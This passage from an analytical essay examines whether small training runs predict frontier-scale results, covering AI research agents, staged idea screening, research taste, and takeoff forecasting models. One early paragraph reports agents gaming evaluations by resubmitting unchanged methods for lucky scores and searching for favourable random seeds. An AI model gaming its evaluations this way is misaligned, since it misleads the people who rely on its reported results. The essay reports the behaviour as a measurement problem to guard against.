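If an agent tries 700 changes that have no effect and keeps each one that beats the best score so far, it will keep about six on average by luck. This is the sum of each change's chance of looking like an improvement, which is 1 in 2 for the first, 1 in 3 for the second, and so on. Karpathy's agent kept 20 changes, and the larger model did get faster, so most of the gain was presumably real. But a few of the 20 could easily have no effect.

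Some agents deliberately exploit random variation in scores. Chen, Wen and Kirchner found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a better score. The agents on the weak-to-strong problem also searched for favourable random seeds. Even without cheating, the best of about 150 noisy scores is, on average, higher than the method's true performance. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge this problem in their own comparison with human researchers.

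Strict rules can guard against lucky results. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (2026) describes 153 agent runs on a public contest to train a 124-million-parameter model in as few steps as possible. To claim a record, an agent had to train its recipe eight times with random seeds it couldn't choose, and the average loss had to beat the target by a margin that would occur by luck only about once in 1,000 tries. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, cut the number of steps from 3,290 to 2,726, compared with the human record of 2,600.

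Those rules don't help if an idea works only on the test used to select it. Liu and colleagues repeated their architecture search with perplexity as the only goal. The new winner had a lower perplexity on LAMBADA than the original winner, 46.4 against 52.3, but it did worse on the other language-modeling text, common-sense questions and retrieval. Uneven tuning can also produce false winners, as it did with the optimizers. Agents may make this worse, because they can run hundreds of experiments to tune a new recipe while the baseline keeps its old settings.

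### Discarded ideas and staged promotion

The usual remedy is to test many ideas in tiny runs, move the best to larger ones, and repeat. Karpathy expects laboratories to have agents tune small models and then "promote the most promising ideas to increasingly larger scales". In *Language Modeling by Language Models*, Cheng, Clark and Richardson (2025) built an early version in which agents proposed 1,162 architectures. The system tested them in models from 14 million to 350 million parameters, testing fewer at each larger size. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a search of similar size, with 1,773 experiments.

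Suppose a developer in the same illustration adds a second stage. After screening 1,000 ideas, it tests the top 20 in large runs that measure their gains exactly, then adopts the best of them.

| r | Adopt the small-run winner | Adopt the best of the top 20 after large runs | Chance that the truly best idea is in the top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.97 | 2.5 | 13% |
| 0.6 | 1.94 | 3.0 | 45% |
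| 0.9 | 2.92 | 3.2 | 95% |

Large runs of all 1,000 ideas would give a gain of 3.24. When the screen is poor, adding a second stage of large runs more than doubles the gain, because they expose the false winners, which then only waste some compute. Most of that gain comes from the large runs. Large runs of twenty ideas picked at random would give 1.87, so screening 1,000 ideas first adds only about 0.65.

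The last column shows that at r = 0.3, the developer has probably discarded the best idea before the first large run starts, and promoting the remaining ideas to later stages can't recover it. More precise small runs don't help if the idea is truly worse at that size. In the earlier worked example, the new method starts out behind, so a more careful screen at 10¹⁷ FLOPs would only make the developer more confident in rejecting it.

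In this illustration, losing the best idea does little harm, because with normally distributed gains several others are nearly as good. Real gains may be less evenly spread. If one idea is worth more than all the others combined, discarding it, which has an 87% chance of happening, would lose most of the total gain.

The known successes reveal little about what the screens missed. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined 77 records in a related contest to train a small model quickly. Those records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43. The third came from the Muon optimizer, whose use in Kimi K2 shows that an idea from a contest with a 124-million-parameter model can reach a much larger one. METR notes that the list leaves out everything that people and agents tried without success. It also expects tricks that work only at small scale not to spread to larger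 models.

Retesting at the same small scale can recover ideas that were rejected because of noise, bugs or an unsuitable recipe, but not ideas that need a bigger model. Prime Intellect found that weaker agents dropped whole families of ideas after one unlucky seed, or took their own bugs as proof that an idea was bad. Stronger agents retested failed ideas whenever the recipe changed. Claude Fable 5 also tested pairs of changes that did harm separately but helped together, and one late retest saved 31 steps.

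For those, a developer has to spend some large runs on ideas that lost. The developer could promote ideas by slope as well as by score, but this takes runs at several sizes for each idea and works only if the slope is measurable at small sizes. Promoting a few losers at random would usually waste the run, but it would also measure r, which indicates how far the developer can trust the screen. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) argues more generally that small runs alone can't establish whether their results carry over. Liu and colleagues' search would be a convenient place to try promoting losers. Training the other 62 candidates at 1.3 billion parameters would take about 5 × 10²² FLOPs, or roughly $92,000 at the prices used earlier, and probably more in practice.

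### What the laboratories have disclosed

Karpathy predicted that every frontier laboratory would use agents this way. The leading developers have published little about agents in their own pretraining research, and none appears to have publicly traced an agent's idea from a small run to a frontier one. They do publish tests of the agents' skill on small tasks. According to Prime Intellect, Anthropic's internal test has agents speed up training on an ordinary processor, and OpenAI's gives them a version of the small-model contest on one H100 for less than a day. These tests measure how well an agent searches but not whether its discoveries still work at larger scale, and Prime Intellect says it has no strong conviction that methods from its own contest would.

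Hugging Face, which hosts open models, gave an agent a more realistic budget of 11,000 H100-hours to choose training data for a 2-billion-parameter model that handles images and text. The agent's mixture raised the average score to 62.8%, from 58.8% with the best mixture people had found in over 200,000 chip-hours of experiments. The team lists larger training budgets as a question for future work.

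Most of what agents have found so far resembles published work. Prime Intellect saw no fundamentally new method in any of its 153 runs, and METR rated the four records that credit an agent as shallow or moderate, though recent human records looked much the same. Familiar ideas are the most likely to have already worked for someone, sometimes in a larger model. The transfer that Karpathy and others observed may therefore overstate how often new ideas would transfer to larger models.

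## Research taste, experiment compute and forecasts of AI takeoff

If AI systems could do all of a developer's research, they might improve training methods faster than people can, and the better methods would produce better AI researchers. Forecasters call this rapid progress an AI takeoff, or a software-only takeoff if it happens while the supply of chips barely grows. In a software-only takeoff, AI researchers could think of far more ideas but would have to test them on about the same compute. Progress would be limited by how much they could learn from the experiments they could run, so forecasts of takeoff depend partly on whether small runs are a good guide to large ones.

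Denain and Wu's estimates, described earlier, imply that at most about 90% of OpenAI's 2024 spending on research and development compute went to experiments. There seems to be no public figure for 2026.

The number of experiments such a share can fund depends on how large each one has to be. If a dollar buys the same compute throughout, OpenAI's 90% would pay for at most 940 experiments that are each 1% as large as its final runs combined, or 9.4 million that are each a millionth as large. For a frontier run of 10²⁶ FLOPs, those sizes are 10²⁴ and 10²⁰ FLOPs. A developer that can trust experiments of the smaller size has plenty of room to run them, even if compute stops growing.

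### Taste in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has built a detailed model of how AI might speed up AI research. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) separates research taste from automated coding, which lets a developer carry out experiments faster. The two come together in

research effort = T × X

where T is taste and X is experiment throughput. A median human researcher has a taste of 1. Throughput depends on experiment compute, C, and coding labour, L:

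X = [a × (C^0.65)^ρ + (1 − a) × (L^0.5)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The exponents 0.65 and 0.5 produce diminishing returns, the parameter a sets the relative weight of compute, and ρ controls how easily labour can replace compute. The exponents and ρ's central value of −0.155 come from the model's original release. Because ρ is negative, adding labour alone can raise throughput only up to a limit.

A researcher at the 99.9th percentile has a taste of 3.7, so each of their experiments is worth 3.7 times as much as a median researcher's. In the equations, once coding labour is unlimited, throughput grows as C^0.65, where C is experiment compute. A taste of 3.7 then has the same effect as multiplying experiment compute by 3.7^(1/0.65), or about 7.5. With less coding labour, extra compute helps less, so matching the same taste takes an even larger increase in compute.

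Software efficiency, S, measures how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. It grows at the rate

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × research effort

where β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Suppose AI taste grows as S^m while compute and throughput stay fixed. The growth rate of S is then proportional to S^(m−β). If m is 0.2 below β, each doubling of efficiency takes 15% longer than the last. If m is 0.2 above β, each takes 13% less time, and progress keeps accelerating until the model reaches its limits. The forecasters call this a taste-only singularity. With the settings that Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, chose for the original release, it had a 38% chance of happening.

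None of these equations includes the size of an experiment relative to the final run. A thousand tiny runs and one large run count the same if they use the same total compute. A lower value for taste or a higher value for β could account for poor transfer, but these constants stay fixed as the frontier moves. The model therefore assumes that transfer stays about as good as it was in the period used to set them.

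A large speedup also doesn't require taste above the human range if compute keeps growing. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses a simpler version with deliberately conservative assumptions. At current rates of growth in compute and algorithms, its median date for automating over 99% of AI research is late 2032. The forecast doesn't cover the case where compute stops growing.

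### What the November update inferred

The project has revised its forecasts twice since August. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two ways to predict when AI will automate coding, one based on how much AI speeds up engineers and the other on revenue. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published in November, changed the forecast much more. It used METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI, to calculate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the project's most aggressive forecast in August had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

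Lifland and colleagues kept the model's existing parameter ranges and discarded simulated futures that didn't match the 1.7. In the median remaining simulation, AI already had the taste of a median researcher in September 2026, and AI matching the best human researchers arrived in February 2027. A simpler method, extending the recent growth of taste in a straight line, gave July or September 2027. They also looked for reasons the model had been wrong, including its parameter values, but reached no firm conclusion.

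The research taste in these simulations is inferred from the overall speed of progress, but other causes could produce the same speed. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that experiment compute is one of them. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute. In Ryan Greenblatt's model, doubling the usual growth of experiment compute would speed up progress by a factor of 1.24, with no change in how much AI helps. If Anthropic's experiment compute grew that fast, the November update attributes to AI some of the speedup that came from running more experiments.

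Tadepalli also compares two measures of how much AI helps researchers. In informal polls, Anthropic staff reported working up to 12 times faster. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to avoid going back from frontier AI to GPT-5.2, an older model. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its staff. Tadepalli calculates that this corresponds to working about 1.3 times faster, which would speed up overall progress by 10 to 12%.

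The OpenAI answers are useful because they put AI help and compute on the same scale, but they are opinions about a hypothetical trade. They also combine faster coding with better choice of experiments, so they don't show how far research taste alone can substitute for compute.

### Total compute or near-frontier experiments

According to Josephson, Tom Davidson also supports his claim that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments by arguing that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed, even though there are fewer truly frontier-scale runs worldwide. If progress strictly required large experiments, a shortage of them should have slowed it.

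That evidence is weaker than it looks. Gundlach and colleagues showed with the transformer that measured progress can continue without new discoveries if an old improvement helps more as compute grows. Better training data could also have sustained the measured progress. Testing the argument properly would require knowing whether developers kept finding new improvements at the same rate, which the overall trend doesn't show.

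Economists study this question using the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute and companies respond by using 2% more compute per researcher, the elasticity is 2. When the elasticity is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for a fixed supply of compute. When it is below 1, they are complements, and the fixed supply of compute eventually limits progress.

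Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated this elasticity in 2025 from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They got about 2.58 when they used total research compute, and about −0.10 when they instead used the number of near-frontier experiments that compute could support. A true elasticity can't be negative, so the second result is best read as zero. An elasticity of zero means that researchers and near-frontier experiments are needed in fixed proportions, so extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

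The same history can support both numbers because frontier runs grew along with research budgets. If a company's research compute and its frontier run both grow a thousandfold, it can run no more near-frontier experiments than before. In the first calculation, the company replaced labour with compute on a huge scale. In the second, each experiment became much more expensive relative to wages, yet the company still ran about as many per researcher.

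The next table shows how much research output would increase under each of these elasticities if labour grew during a takeoff while compute or experiments stayed fixed, assuming both inputs start with equal weight. The middle row uses the AI Futures Model's ρ, which corresponds to an elasticity of 1/(1 − ρ), or 0.87, but leaves out the model's other diminishing returns.

| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
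|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (total compute) | 4.6 | 330 | no limit |
| 0.87 (AI Futures Model) | 2.9 | 13 | 88 |
| 0 (near-frontier experiments) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With four companies and about ten years of data, neither estimate can be precise. They differ mostly because they make different assumptions about how results transfer between scales, so more years of the same data wouldn't settle which is right. Using total compute assumes that the size of an experiment doesn't matter. Counting only near-frontier experiments assumes that the useful size grows in step with the frontier. The second approach makes transfer explicit but treats it as all-or-nothing, since it gives no separate value to runs below the required size.

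### Within two orders of magnitude?

A thought experiment about three companies led to a more detailed argument about how large test runs must be. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, give each company the same total compute but different amounts of labour and time:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
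| Their ability | median at a frontier company | similar to frontier companies now | that of the world's 100 best |
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

They argue that if SlowCorp would make much less progress than NormalCorp, AutomatedCorp should make much more. They doubt that limits on compute would cancel most of the benefit of automation, because compute for AI research has grown by over seven orders of magnitude since 2012 and labour has remained useful throughout.

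In the LessWrong comments on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, one reader replied that the real bottleneck may be the number of near-frontier experiments, which didn't grow over the period under discussion. Another guessed that developers typically prove new training methods within two orders of magnitude of the final run's compute. That reader had no inside knowledge or figures, but cited an interview in which Sholto Douglas said that what helps at smaller scales can hurt at larger ones.

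The objection was that this view, taken literally, implies that all past algorithmic progress is irrelevant to any future system that needs 10 to 100 times today's compute. Yet developers still use transformers and mixture of experts, which researchers found in much smaller runs. The reply was that old gains accumulate, but finding new ones takes more and more resources.

The objection refutes the claim that small runs teach nothing, but it doesn't show that developers can skip retesting an idea as models grow. A developer can first test an idea in a run of 10¹⁹ FLOPs, then retest it at every 100-fold increase in compute. Testing 20 ideas at 1% of frontier compute each takes a fifth as much compute as one frontier run, or about $38 million at the prices used earlier. The developer can afford that if it has already used small runs to pick 20 good candidates. If small runs rank ideas badly,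 it has to test hundreds at that size, and the compute shortage becomes serious.

The published cases don't establish two orders of magnitude as a general rule. Hoffmann and colleagues extrapolated by a factor of nearly 200 to build Chinchilla, but Porian and colleagues later recovered Chinchilla's size from runs 23,000 times smaller. How close an experiment must be to full scale probably depends on the idea, since a change in normalization can show its benefit in a tiny model, while training for reasoning needs a capable one.

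One way to include this in a takeoff model is to let the information from an experiment fall gradually as the experiment gets smaller:

information per experiment = (experiment compute / frontier compute)^k

Suppose the information from an experiment is proportional to its compute raised to the power k. With k = 1, an experiment a tenth as large gives a tenth as much information, so only total compute matters. With k = 0.3, it gives about half as much, so ten small experiments give as much as five large ones, and AI researchers could use their extra labour well by running many small experiments. With k = 2, they should run a few large ones instead. This is only a sketch, because many small runs can all be wrong in the same direction, and repeating them doesn't remove that error. Developers could still estimate k from their own records, separately for architectures, data and reinforcement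 learning.

A commenter on *Slow corporations* suggested that AutomatedCorp could also choose a smaller final run, of about 10²⁵ FLOPs instead of a thousand times more, so that it could run many near-frontier experiments. The commenter estimated that this would give up a bit more than four years of algorithmic progress, which rapid research might soon recover. But the loss is larger if the gains from algorithmic improvements grow with compute. The transformer's gain over the LSTM, for example, grew by a factor of 1.9 for each tenfold increase in compute. An improvement that scaled the same way would have a gain about seven times smaller in the smaller run.

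### Poor transfer and the value of taste

Research taste seems more valuable when small runs can't show which ideas will work at a larger scale, because someone has to judge instead. Taste also seems harder to acquire in that case, because people and AI systems learn judgement partly by seeing how their ideas turn out.

A calculation like the one for AI agents that screen ideas supports the first inference. Suppose a small run's result has correlation r with an idea's gain in a large run, a researcher's judgement has correlation 0.4, and the errors of the two are independent. The best combination of both predicts the large gain with these correlations:

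| Small run alone (r) | Small run and judgement | Increase in the expected gain of the top choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.47 | 58% |
| 0.6 | 0.66 | 9% |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.4% |

The same judgement helps far more when transfer is poor, but it doesn't make up for the poor transfer. With 100 ideas, judgement raises the expected gain from 0.75 to 1.19 standard deviations when transfer is poor (r = 0.3), while small runs alone give 2.26 when transfer is good (r = 0.9).

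The calculation assumes that the researcher knows something the small run doesn't show, which the second inference puts in doubt. Suppose an AI system learns only from small runs, until its predictions of their results correlate at 0.6 with the actual results. If small-run results correlate with large-scale gains at r = 0.3, the system's predictions correlate with those gains at only 0.18, and they add nothing once the developer has done the small run. The system can save compute by skipping small runs it expects to fail, but it can't tell when a small run is misleading.

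Learning directly from large runs is slow and expensive. If a judge's predictions have a correlation of 0.4 with large-run gains, a developer needs about 47 results for an 80% chance of detecting that correlation at the usual level of statistical significance. If each result cost 1% as much as a frontier run, the total would be about $90 million. Developers already have some large-run results, but mostly for ideas that did well in small runs, so a judge who learned from them would see few ideas that small runs wrongly rejected. Judgement learned at one scale may also become less reliable as frontier runs get larger.

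However, researchers can learn from theory and small models as well as from the final scores of large runs, because they can work out or measure the causes of some mismatches there. μP predicts how learning rates should change with width, and growing attention scores are an early sign of instability that appears before the loss gets worse. A researcher who understands these mechanisms can have good judgement without having seen 47 large runs. The second inference is strongest for ideas whose failures nobody can yet explain.

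Current tests of AI research taste don't measure how well models predict which training ideas will help at frontier scale. Baig, Joren and Benton asked models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for experienced researchers. This test measures agreement with experts, who could be wrong about which project would succeed. *LLMs don’t have superhuman research taste* uses citation velocity, the rate at which a paper gains citations, as a stand-in for the quality of an idea, but a method can attract many citations without helping a frontier model.

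A more relevant test could use the existing runs by Magnusson and colleagues, in which small models picked the wrong dataset for about 20% of pairs. Researchers and AI systems that haven't seen the published results could be given the small-run results and descriptions of the datasets, then predict which pairs would reverse order at larger scale. Some reversals are only noise, so even a perfect judge wouldn't predict them all, but doing better than chance would show that a judge knows something that can't be learned from the small runs alone.

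### When larger runs make ideas easier to find

Forethought argues that larger experiments reduce the need for research taste, and uses the transformer as an example. If nobody had invented the transformer before 2026, a badly implemented one might be only 100 times as efficient as an LSTM instead of 1,000 times, but anyone who tried it would still notice the gain. At a smaller scale, the same bad implementation could hide the gain entirely.

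This argument applies only while experiments are getting larger, and only to gains that grow with scale. In a software-only takeoff, experiments don't get larger, so ideas that would look good only at the next scale go undiscovered. When gains shrink or reverse with scale, larger experiments expose the failure, and a developer who can't run them still needs research taste to avoid promoting the wrong ideas.

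Forethought thinks scale-dependent gains could make a software-only takeoff either less or more likely. They could make it less likely by lowering estimates of past progress at fixed compute. In its comparison of growing and fixed compute, described earlier, efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute grew, but would have doubled every 13 months at a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOPs. Nearly all of the progress at fixed compute came from the transformer, so without another discovery that large, the doubling time would be much longer.

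Ideas that work only at large scale could make an AI takeoff more likely, because they make past progress a poorer guide to the future. If training runs reach 10³² FLOPs before a takeoff starts, AI researchers could find many improvements that weren't available at 10²⁷, even if compute then stops growing. This widens the uncertainty more than it raises the central estimate, since there may turn out to be few such improvements. It also suggests that a takeoff beginning just after a rapid increase in compute would have more unexplored ideas within reach than one beginning after years at the same scale.

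Epoch AI describes two corrections to takeoff models that have opposite effects. Many models use the returns to software research, which equal 1 if doubling cumulative research effort doubles software efficiency. If the returns are above 1, progress can accelerate without more compute. Published estimates range from below 1 to above it. Some assume that efficiency improves threefold a year, while Anson Ho's best guess for Epoch AI is tenfold. One correction is to use the tenfold figure, which multiplies the estimated returns by log 10 / log 3, or about 2.1, for the same growth in research effort.

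The second correction accounts for progress that came from scaling up training compute. Epoch AI knows of no takeoff model that includes this correction explicitly, though some include the compute used for experiments. If Forethought's 7 and 13 months are about right, the correction multiplies the returns by 7/13, or 0.54. An initial estimate of 1 then becomes about 1.1 after both corrections. Ho's 80% interval for yearly progress, from 2 to 50 times, gives a corrected figure from 0.3 to 1.9, which could be on either side of the threshold. Ho now considers a software-only takeoff less likely than before but doesn't rule it out, partly because better data and reinforcement learning environments may depend less on training compute.

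DeepSeek-V3 shows that a developer with limited chips can still make substantial progress. Josephson notes that its final training run took 2.8 million GPU-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. But Josephson points out that DeepSeek-V3's most important methods work best at scale, and that a small team with frozen compute might not have been able to develop them.

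The distinction also matters for policy. Forethought discusses a proposed treaty that would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOPs and also restrict algorithmic research, on the grounds that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. At that rate, a run at the cap in ten years would match a run today with about 59,000 times as much compute. If efficiency doubled every 13 months, the factor would be about 600. The cap would then lose its effect much more slowly than the treaty's figure implies, and the case for also restricting research would be weaker.

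The opposite policy, slowing algorithmic progress while training runs grow, looks harder. *AI 2040*, a plan by the AI Futures Project, proposes this, with training runs growing from 10²⁶ FLOPs to 10³² by 2035. Forethought doubts that developers could avoid finding improvements that larger runs make obvious. Existing improvements would also become more valuable. If an improvement's gain grows by a factor of 1.9 with each tenfold increase in compute, the gain would be 47 times larger at 10³² FLOPs than at 10²⁶.
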